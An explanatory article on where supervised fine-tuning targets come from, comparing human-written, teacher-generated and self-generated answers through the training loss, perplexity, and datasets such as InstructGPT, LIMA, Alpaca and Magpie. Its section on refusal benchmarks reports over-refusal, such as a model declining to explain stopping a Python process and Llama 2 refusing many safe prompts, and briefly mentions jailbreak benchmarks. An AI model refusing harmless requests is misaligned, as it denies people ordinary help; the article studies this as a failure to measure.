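# Where supervised fine-tuning targets come from: human-written, synthetic and self-generated completions

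## What is a fine-tuning target, and where can it come from?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on prompts paired with answers, which the model learns to reproduce. Each answer is called a target. Developers use SFT to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and later to give a working assistant a new skill or habit, such as declining dangerous requests. People can write the targets, another language model can generate them, or developers can sample them from the model they are about to train. Much recent research examines what difference this choice makes.

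### From base model to assistant

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, by training the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the pretrained model a base model until developers train it further to follow instructions or suit human preferences.

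Base models are poor at following instructions because they continue a text rather than answer it. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more such questions. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from early work with GPT in which the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

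SFT fixes this with few changes to the pretraining method. Developers wrap each prompt and target in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, then continue next-token training. The loss function, whose value training tries to minimize, is the same as in pretraining, but the learning rate is usually ten to a hundred times lower. Developers also usually mask the prompt, so that the model is updated only on its predictions of the target's tokens. The RLHF Book includes a small exercise that trains a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a dataset of human-written answers. At the start the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops.

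Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates its own answers during training and learns from a score for each one instead of copying a fixed text.

### The loss, and a worked example

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the target's tokens. The SFT loss on one pair is the negative log-probability of the target given the prompt, added up token by token:

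L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training lowers L by raising the probability of each target token at its position. L has no term for meaning, so if the target is "Paris is the capital", then "The capital is Paris" does not match from the first token, even though it means the same thing. The model therefore learns the target's wording, length and tone along with its content.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe this as a "one-hot" target because at every position the loss pulls the model towards a distribution with probability 1 on the token in the dataset and 0 on every other token. This target is right only when the dataset's token is the only good choice, which is rare. They change the loss so that plausible alternatives get some of the probability. They also observe that changing the training text,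 for instance by using model-generated answers, is another way to address the same problem.

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. If the model gives the target token probability p, the gradient for its logit is p − 1, so training pushes that logit up in proportion to 1 − p. It pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's predicted probability.

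Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, expresses the same information on a more readable scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The following example uses two invented three-token targets, one from a person and one from the model itself.

| | Human-written target | Self-generated target |
|---|---|---|
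| Probability of each token | 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Loss on each token | 1.61, 3.00, 2.30 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.36 |
| Total loss | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 10 | about 1.26 |
| Upward push on each token's score | 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

The human target's pushes add up to 2.65 and the self-generated target's to 0.6. At the second position of the human target, 95% of the model's probability sits on other tokens, and training has to move it off them. Those other tokens may have been perfectly good ways to go on. The self-generated target mostly confirms choices the model would have made anyway. (These are pushes on scores. How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate and on how the scores depend on the weights, but the comparison gives the right idea.)

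If developers sample a very large number of answers from a model and train it on all of them, unfiltered, the expected update at the start of training is zero. The model's own probabilities determine how often each token appears as a target, so the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. What the model learns from a self-generated dataset must therefore come mostly from something that upsets this balance, such as a filter that removes wrong answers, or an extra instruction that is present during sampling and absent during training.

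### Three sources and two questions

A human-written target is a completion that a person composed. A synthetic target comes from a model other than the one in training, called the teacher. A self-generated target comes from a frozen copy of the model in training, which keeps the weights the model had before this round. The frozen copy may be a base model or an assistant that has already been through SFT.

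Usage in the field is looser than this. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data "generated in some part from another AI model", which he says is very broad. It can cover a dataset in which people wrote every answer, as long as a model wrote the prompts. For SFT, the more useful test is who wrote the answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe a safety dataset in which researchers picked harmful questions from existing collections, a language model paraphrased the questions and wrote safe answers, and people then checked the answers by hand. Its targets are synthetic by this test, even though people selected the questions and checked the answers.

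Sources of fine-tuning targets differ in who wrote the text and how probable the text already is under the model being trained. These two properties usually go together. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 1.55 for self-generated safety answers on one small model, compared with 7.35 for a teacher-written set. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also reports lower perplexity for a model's own reasoning than for GPT-4o's.

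Who wrote a target doesn't always indicate how likely it is under the model being trained. A person who answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris." has probably written something that any competent assistant model would give a high probability. Lee and colleagues take a model that tends to comply with harmful requests, get refusals from it by putting an instruction to refuse before the prompt, and then train it on those refusals without the instruction. The model wrote every word, but some of those words may be much less likely without the instruction. Editing a target after sampling can also make it less likely.

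The label depends on which model is being trained as well as on the text. Lee and colleagues also trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, on each other's datasets. An answer from the Qwen model is self-generated when it is used to train the Qwen model and synthetic when it is used to train the DeepSeek one. The text is the same in both cases, but the two models assign it different probabilities.

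### Distance, drift and forgetting

Perplexity scores a text. To compare two whole distributions, such as a teacher's answers and a student's, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z) / Q(z)]

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37.

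Lambert shows that the average loss on text from a source equals the source's entropy (how varied its text is) plus the KL divergence from the source to the model. The entropy does not depend on the model, so minimising the SFT loss brings the model closer to the source of the targets. By the same identity, low perplexity means that the source is close to the model, but high perplexity may mean either that the source is far away or just that its text is varied.

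The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from RL, which treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token. On-policy text is sampled from the model's current weights, and off-policy text comes from any other source. Human-written and synthetic targets are off-policy throughout training. Self-generated targets start out on-policy, or close to it, but become less so as training changes the weights and the dataset stays fixed. Lee and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes an intermediate case, calling data "approximately on-policy" when the model generates it afresh at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training set).

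Whose text a model trains on can matter even when the answers are equally good. Lambert's explanation is that a student trained on a teacher's text learns only to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. One slightly odd token can take it into a context it never saw in training, where another mistake is more likely. In the theory of imitation learning, a learner that errs at rate ε per step on the teacher's path can accumulate a loss of order εL² over L steps. Training on the learner's own path with a teacher's corrections reduces this to order εL. Lambert treats the result as more of an analogy than a theorem for language models, which seems right, since a differently worded sentence is often not a mistake.

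Forgetting is the loss of abilities or behaviours that fine-tuning was not meant to change. Researchers usually measure it by how far training lowers scores on tests unrelated to the new task. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, did this with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics, using one test of truthfulness and one of general knowledge. A mild run raised the mathematics score from 0.448 to 0.512 and left the average of the other two almost unchanged. A run with settings meant to provoke forgetting lowered that average by 0.0635 and reduced the mathematics score to 0.420. The experiment used one small model on one graphics card, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they suggest that how aggressively a model is trained can matter a great deal, so a fair comparison of target sources has to hold that fixed.

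### Refusals and how researchers score them

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "How do I kill a Python process?" (how to stop a running program) by saying it can't give instructions for violence. That reply is useless, but both it and the correct answer are harmless, so a classifier that only detects harm cannot tell them apart. This is one reason the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard, a guard model (a classifier for the safety of conversations) that labels refusal separately from harm.

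*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), video games and historical events. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, most of them small edits of the safe ones. Annotators marked each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model declines and then answers anyway. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Refusal rates have since fallen. The Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues started from refused between 0.4% and 5.2%, though a guard model labelled those responses. A low refusal rate on the safe prompts does not show that a model can tell safe prompts from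 unsafe ones. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts but also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

Three other benchmarks measure the opposite failure.

- HarmBench. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, across seven categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. The headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that get the model to produce the behaviour, as judged by a classifier.
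- StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden prompts in six categories. They thought earlier scoring gave too much credit to any response that wasn't an outright refusal, however vacuous. Their own score is zero for a refusal and otherwise the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing the answer is.
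- WildJailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced this set of 262,000 prompt–response pairs, mainly as training data. Its prompts are harmful or benign, and either direct or adversarial; the adversarial ones use jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) mined from real chat logs. A separate evaluation set has 2,000 harmful and 210 benign adversarial prompts.

Researchers often reuse the benchmarks' prompts but change the scoring. Lee and colleagues sample one response to each harmful prompt, label it with the guard model Llama-Guard-3, and report the percentage of harmful responses on each of the three benchmarks. On XSTest, they report the percentage of safe prompts refused. Lower is better on all four, and their "safety average" is the mean of the four percentages. A model that refused everything would do very well on the three harmful-prompt benchmarks but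 score 100% on XSTest, the worst possible result.

Their StrongREJECT figure is therefore the share of responses that were harmful, and it isn't comparable with the graded score that Souly and colleagues designed. HarmBench attack success rates need similar care because they depend on the attack used. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, under older scoring methods, changing the number of tokens a model could generate could change the rate by up to 30%. It is much safer to compare results within one paper than between papers.

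## How do people write targets, and what are they still needed for?

The developers of the first assistants needed people to write their targets, because no existing model followed instructions well enough to generate them. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI found its writers and what it asked them to do.

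### How OpenAI collected its demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates first went through a screening process with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as violent or political passages, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the researchers' own.
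- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to get a team with wide coverage.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two parts and 6 out of 7 on the written answers, though the final choice was subjective.

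Few customers were sending GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions, so the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Once customers could try an early model trained on this material, OpenAI added their prompts too. It removed near-duplicates and personal details and took at most 200 prompts from each user.

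For each prompt, a contractor worked out what the user wanted and wrote an answer, which OpenAI calls a demonstration. Contractors skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that order for its final evaluations. It answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room and amended confusing instructions during the project.

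This process gave OpenAI 12,725 training examples, but people wrote less than that number suggests. When a contractor supplied an instruction with several worked examples, OpenAI turned it into several training examples by showing different selections of the worked examples. The demonstrations were also short. Half of those for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and half of those for customers' prompts had 39 or fewer.

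Labellers still preferred the model fine-tuned on demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one trained on demonstrations, a much smaller set that was closer to real use. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

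### Three open datasets

Companies often keep data of this kind private. Three human-written datasets from 2023 let outside researchers see what such targets look like.

| | Dolly | OpenAssistant | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 15,000 prompt–answer pairs | 161,443 messages, of which 69,614 are assistant replies | 1,000 prompt–answer pairs |
| Writers | About 5,000 employees of Databricks | More than 13,500 volunteers | Mostly users of public websites, plus the researchers |
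| Purpose | Training data that businesses can use | Open data for research on assistants, in 35 languages | A test of how few examples are enough |

Databricks, a data software company, made Dolly to help businesses build their own models. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew, "We're trying to show the model how to behave" (*why databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). Willison notes in *Free Dolly* that, unlike Dolly, other instruction-tuned models of the time used training sets derived from GPT-3. The dataset's TensorFlow page says that its task types come from the InstructGPT paper and its licence allows commercial use. The writers averaged about three pairs each, so they got little practice. The model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *databricks dolly v2 12b*, warns that the data may contain typos and factual errors.

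OpenAssistant split the work into small tasks for volunteers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). One volunteer might write an opening prompt, another reply as the assistant, and a third continue as the user. Others labelled messages for spam and quality and ranked competing replies. The rankings let developers train on only the best replies. Contributors earned points, many of them based on how others judged their work, and moderators reviewed messages that volunteers flagged.

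The project still had the usual problems of volunteer work. A few very active people wrote a significant share of the messages, and 89.1% of the annotators identified as male, going by a survey with 270 respondents. The evidence that the data improves models is also mixed. Kilcher and colleagues say that their fine-tuned models consistently beat the base models on a set of standard language tests. The average score of a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model did rise from 72.29 to 74.04, but a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model went from 60.33 to 60.28, which is no improvement at all. (These tests cover things like reading comprehension and common sense, so they may miss much of what assistant training is for.)

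### LIMA and the claim that a thousand examples suffice

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was more an experiment than a resource. It proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for the later training.

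LIMA took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, including a handful of refusals. The Stack Exchange answers had to have at least 10 net votes and be 1,200 to 4,096 characters long. The team also dropped answers written in the first person and removed links to make the rest sound more like an assistant's.

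LIMA had far fewer prompts than InstructGPT but slightly more answer text. Multiplying the number of examples by the average lengths in the two papers gives about 685,000 tokens of answers for LIMA and about 620,000 for all of InstructGPT's demonstrations, including those held back for validation. More than half of LIMA's answer text came from wikiHow, and only about a tenth came from the researchers' own answers.

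Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the set to produce LIMA, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated examples. In separate tests with a smaller model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not improve it further.

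These are impressive results for so little data, but the 43% figure includes ties, so workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. Zhou and colleagues also say that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer. LIMA also didn't learn everything about format from a thousand single-turn examples. In 6 of 10 test conversations, it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Most of these failures went away after the team added 30 example dialogues.

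Later work supports the claim about style much more than the claim about ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either grade-school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. Task-specific training gave far better accuracy. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model, even though that model got many of the problems wrong. This seriously weakens the original evidence, which rested mostly on such preferences.

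*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the research since LIMA and similarly finds that much of the difference between a base model and an assistant lies in a narrow range of stylistic tokens, but that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. Consistent with this, OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for teaching reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts, according to Lambert. So a thousand careful examples can probably teach a strong base model to sound like an assistant, but they aren't a general way to make it more capable.

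### Why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations

Meta came to a similar conclusion about quality while building Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that publicly available instruction data was not varied or good enough. Results improved notably when they set aside millions of outside examples and used a few thousand from their own contractors. In one of the contractors' examples, the annotator wrote both a request for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements and the poem itself. Meta stopped collecting such examples at 27,540, having decided that it didn't need many more human answers.

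The decision followed a check of 180 examples, in which the team manually compared the annotators' answers with answers from the fine-tuned model. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones. Paying people to write more answers of about the same standard made little sense, so Meta moved its annotation effort to preferences. An annotator would write a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, pick the better one and say how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, roughly fifty for every demonstration. It used them to train a reward model, which scores answers, and used the scores to improve Llama 2.

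The check is weak evidence, because Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the model's answer won, and the people comparing the answers were also building the model. Their wider argument, which doesn't depend on the check, is that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their answers learns the worst of this writing along with the best. They also argue that the best annotators' ability limits what the model can learn by copying. Comparing answers is easier, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

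Human preferences were an intermediate step in replacing human-written targets with model-written ones. Lambert says that models of Llama 2's generation weren't reliable enough to generate or supervise training data, and that this changed with GPT-4. This needn't conflict with Meta's finding, because a model can match a typical annotator on many prompts and still make too many mistakes for its answers to be used unchecked. Llama 2's own answers became useful as targets once a reward model, trained on human choices, had selected the best of them.

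### Other weaknesses of human-written targets

Individual skill explains only part of the variation between writers. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different annotation companies led to markedly different model performance, so hiring a reputable supplier doesn't guarantee good data.

Cost is a more obvious problem. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. Writing a full answer usually takes longer than choosing between two, so it presumably costs more. Speed matters too, because a developer who can generate a new dataset quickly can try more ideas. Zhou and colleagues wrote only 200 answers themselves, but still named the mental effort as the main limitation of their approach.

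People also tend to leave things out. Someone who knows how to solve a problem may write only the answer, and the SFT loss then trains the model to answer immediately, without writing any steps first. InstructGPT's demonstrations had a median length of 18 tokens, which left very little room for working, although many of the tasks may not have needed any. In early experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that beginning answers by acknowledging the question generally helped. They suggest that this helps the model form a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written out as text. Human writers can also include facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and training on these may encourage it to make things up.

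Annotators use language models, which undermines the category of human-written targets more than any other problem. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) measured this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, by asking workers to summarise text. The researchers combined a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries with records of the workers' keystrokes, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries. A follow-up on another platform, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), used two further signs of model use: finishing faster than a person feasibly could, and pasting in traces of ChatGPT's web interface.

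The 33–46% figure is from 2023 and covers one task that is very easy to hand to a chatbot. It could be much too high for screened experts and much too low for ordinary crowd work today. But it does show that a dataset's "human-written" label needs checking. OpenAssistant's guidelines forbade pasting text from ChatGPT, and its moderators banned people they caught. Kilcher and colleagues also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but they acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably got through. A target that a contributor pasted from a chatbot is synthetic, and it comes from a teacher model that the developer didn't choose and can't identify.

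### What people still write

As of 2026, Lambert thinks synthetic data has "largely won" for SFT, because at scale a strong model writes better answers than most people. People now work more on tasks related to the targets than on writing them. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's summary of the book chapter behind Lambert's lecture, lists several jobs that still need people.

People are still needed to establish correct answers. If an expert writes a hard mathematics problem and its solution, a program can compare a model's attempts with that reference answer and keep only the correct ones. The model writes every target, but the dataset still depends on the expert being right. People are also still needed for the newest and most difficult problems, at the limit of what models can do. A developer with a weaker model can copy from a stronger one, but the developer of the strongest model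 has no better model to copy from.

People also set objectives and design benchmarks. A rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading an answer, can express an objective in a form that training can use. Rubrics are most useful where no single answer is correct, as in creative writing. A model can do most of the routine work here too. Manning's summary recommends starting with one basic rubric for a whole subject and having a model apply it to each prompt. Lambert describes people curating the data that starts progress on a new ability, after which models produce more of it. People may also correct a model's draft instead of writing an answer from scratch.

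Whether people are still needed is less settled for preference data than for demonstrations. Academic studies often find that model judgements work about as well as human ones, but Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but can repeat the same error across a whole dataset. Some recent studies get the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

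All of this comes from one well-informed researcher, and laboratories that see human data as an advantage have little reason to publish how much they buy or what they use it for. Lambert notes that no study has worked out the right balance between human and model feedback across all subjects, partly because academic researchers find it hard to get good human data.

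## How are targets generated by another model?

Developers who want synthetic targets need a teacher, a stock of prompts and a way to throw out bad answers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts from people, or have a model write them.
2. Have the teacher answer each prompt.
3. Filter out answers that are wrong, unsafe or badly formatted.
4. Remove duplicates, and any prompts that overlap with tests the student will take later.
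5. Train the student on the remaining pairs with the usual SFT loss.

People in the field call this distillation, a word that also has an older and narrower meaning. In the older form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In principle a student could match the teacher over whole answers instead, by minimising

−Σᵤ q(u | x) log p(u | x)

where q(u | x) is the teacher's probability of giving answer u to prompt x, and p(u | x) is the student's. The sum runs over every answer the teacher could possibly give, so nobody can compute it. Lambert shows that SFT on synthetic targets is what remains if the teacher writes one likely answer and the developer treats it as the only one. This is a crude approximation, but it needs nothing from the teacher except text. Matching probabilities token by token requires access to those probabilities, and a teacher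 and student that split text into tokens in the same way.

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98% of the data that NVIDIA used to turn its base model into an assistant, though that figure includes preference data as well as SFT targets.

### Alpaca

Alpaca, a model from Stanford, is an early example of the whole procedure. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They showed these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write 52,000 more instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these pairs took three hours on eight graphics cards and cost less than $100.

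Five of the authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. That is a strong result for $600, but the judges had built the model, and they made fewer than 200 comparisons, all on single-turn prompts. Alpaca also gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it hasn't been since 1974. Its answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short.

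Many providers' terms forbid training competing models on their outputs, and OpenAI's were one reason why Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic use.

### Better prompts: Evol-Instruct and Magpie

When a model writes new prompts from a small set of examples, the new prompts tend to resemble the examples. Few prompts written by people are difficult. Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), addresses both problems by having a model rewrite existing prompts over several rounds.

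In each round, the method picks one of six rewriting instructions at random for each prompt. Five make the prompt harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or attaching complicated input such as a block of data. To stop the difficulty from rising too quickly, the rewriting instructions limit the model to adding 10 to 20 words at a time. The sixth has the model write a new prompt in the same subject area but on a rarer topic.

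ChatGPT did the rewriting and also answered each new prompt. The researchers then discarded a rewritten prompt if any of these applied:

- ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the original.
- The answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, which they took as a sign that the model couldn't cope with the prompt.
- The answer consisted only of punctuation and very common words.
- The prompt had copied phrases from the rewriting instructions, such as "rewritten prompt".

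The original prompt went back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 prompts into 250,000. (The "sorry" rule presumably also removed most short refusals, so a student trained on this data would have seen few of them.)

The researchers trained a LLaMA model on 70,000 of these pairs and compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the targets in both cases, so the main difference was in the prompts. Human judges preferred the Evol-Instruct model, whose win rate was 12.4 points higher on the researchers' own test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set. The gap was probably larger on the researchers' test set partly because they built it to include more hard questions.

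*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no starting examples. It sends an assistant model only the part of the chat template that opens a user's turn, then lets the model continue. Because the model has learned from conversations in this format, it writes something a user might plausibly ask. *Magpie* then puts that question into the full template and has the same model answer it. A system prompt can steer the questions towards a subject such as mathematics or a language such as Chinese.

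Magpie collected 3 million instruction-response pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at about $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version, at about $1.10 per thousand. The paper calls its method "self-synthesis", but the targets were synthetic rather than self-generated, because instruction-tuned models generated the pairs and base models with different weights were trained on them.

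Training on Magpie's targets produced a model that scored well when another model judged its answers, but less well on mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a Llama 3 base model trained on 300,000 filtered pairs won 25.1% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. Meta's assistant version of the same base model won 22.9%, and the best of the other public SFT datasets reached 14.6%. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the same Magpie-trained model solved only 47.9%, compared with 71.7% for Meta's version. Adding 150,000 pairs on mathematics, code and reasoning raised this to 63.1%. Xu and colleagues attributed the weakness to how few reasoning prompts the original data contained.

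### More answers or more questions?

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on several teacher-written answers to each existing question or on more questions. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024), from Scale AI, compares three strategies. One of its starting questions is how many times the Earth rotates on its axis in a day. The first strategy is to collect differently worded answers to that question. The second is to rephrase the question, for instance by asking about a 24-hour period. The third is to write a new question with a different answer, such as how many times the Moon rotates while it orbits the Earth twice.

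Llama 3.1 70B acted as teacher and Llama 2 7B Chat as student. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and science questions. These are the student's scores on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Strategy | 100 starting questions, 1,000 examples | 100 starting questions, 100,000 examples | 7,500 starting questions, 1,000 examples | 7,500 starting questions, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
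| More answers | 25.9 | 32.1 | 29.6 | 65.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 27.5 | 41.7 | 31.1 | 67.6 |
| New questions | 26.8 | 53.5 | 27.8 | 68.2 |

The choice matters a lot when there are few starting questions and many examples, and very little otherwise. A model learns much less from a thousand answers to the same question than from a thousand answers to different questions.

The table compares equal numbers of examples, which favours the two strategies that change the question. These need one model call for the question and another for the answer, so Chan and colleagues count each example as two calls instead of one. With 100 starting questions, 5,000 calls would produce either 5,000 extra answers, for a score of 32.0%, or 2,500 new questions, for 33.0%. With 50,000 calls, extra answers score 34.1% and new questions 46.3%. Across the three tasks, new questions became the better use of calls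 at 27 to 51 calls per starting question for the smallest sets, and at about 17 on average for the larger ones.

Writing new questions requires a capable model. When Llama 2 7B wrote them, the student's accuracy was about 15% lower than with the other question writers tested. Rephrasing worked well even with weak models, so a developer can save money by using one for that task.

Chan and colleagues trained students on database queries with and without the teacher's wrong answers and, surprisingly, found no significant benefit from removing them, even with the number of examples held equal. They suggest two possible reasons. A strong teacher's wrong answers may still be useful to a weak student, and filtering removed about 10% of the questions entirely. This was one task with a good teacher, so it doesn't show that correctness is unimportant, but it does suggest that a developer who can't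 check every answer may not lose much.

### Some recent recipes

Developers can reuse the prompts from an existing dataset and replace the answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI built the SFT data for its Instruct model from earlier datasets, real conversations with ChatGPT, and new prompts on science, instruction following and the use of software tools. The institute replaced old answers written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. It also removed reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. It then ran experiments around a base mix of 100,000 examples to help choose the proportions of the sources.

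The Instruct model still benefited indirectly from reasoning traces, because its training started from another Olmo 3 model that had already been through SFT for reasoning. The institute found that this significantly improved the result.

NVIDIA used open models as teachers for part of Nemotron 3 Nano's data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes generating several solutions to mathematics and coding problems, then having GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 write reasoning traces to choose between them. For other data, NVIDIA generated variants of hard questions and scientific articles. A judge model removed variants that broke the required format, changed the original intent or contained inconsistent reasoning. A safety classifier filtered the answers to unsafe prompts.

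*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes training models to carry out command-line tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated both the tasks and the trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an attempt. The researchers chose it because it did well on Terminal-Bench 2.0, their target benchmark. They removed every prompt that shared a run of 14 tokens with that benchmark, along with responses that contained Chinese characters or "identity leaks", meaning text that reveals which model wrote them. They also tried removing unfinished attempts, to make the student model less likely to produce long, unfocused output, and keeping only attempts that passed automated tests.

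A student model can learn to introduce itself by its teacher's name if the synthetic data isn't filtered for such identity leaks. This problem was known by 2024, when Google's *Gemma* listed "mistaken self-identification" among the things filtered out of its synthetic data, along with personal information, toxic text and duplicates.

Datasets now pass from one developer to another, which makes it harder to know who originally wrote a model's targets. The SFT data for *Motif 3* (2026) came mainly from NVIDIA's published Nemotron datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes using one such dataset, which NVIDIA had generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset has to meet conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. DeepSeek-R1, a popular teacher, itself learned from synthetic data produced in earlier stages of its training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*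 (2025) argues that DeepSeek probably filtered this data heavily and corrected some of it, so the human-sounding reasoning of R1, and of any student trained on its traces, may partly reflect the taste of R1's developers.

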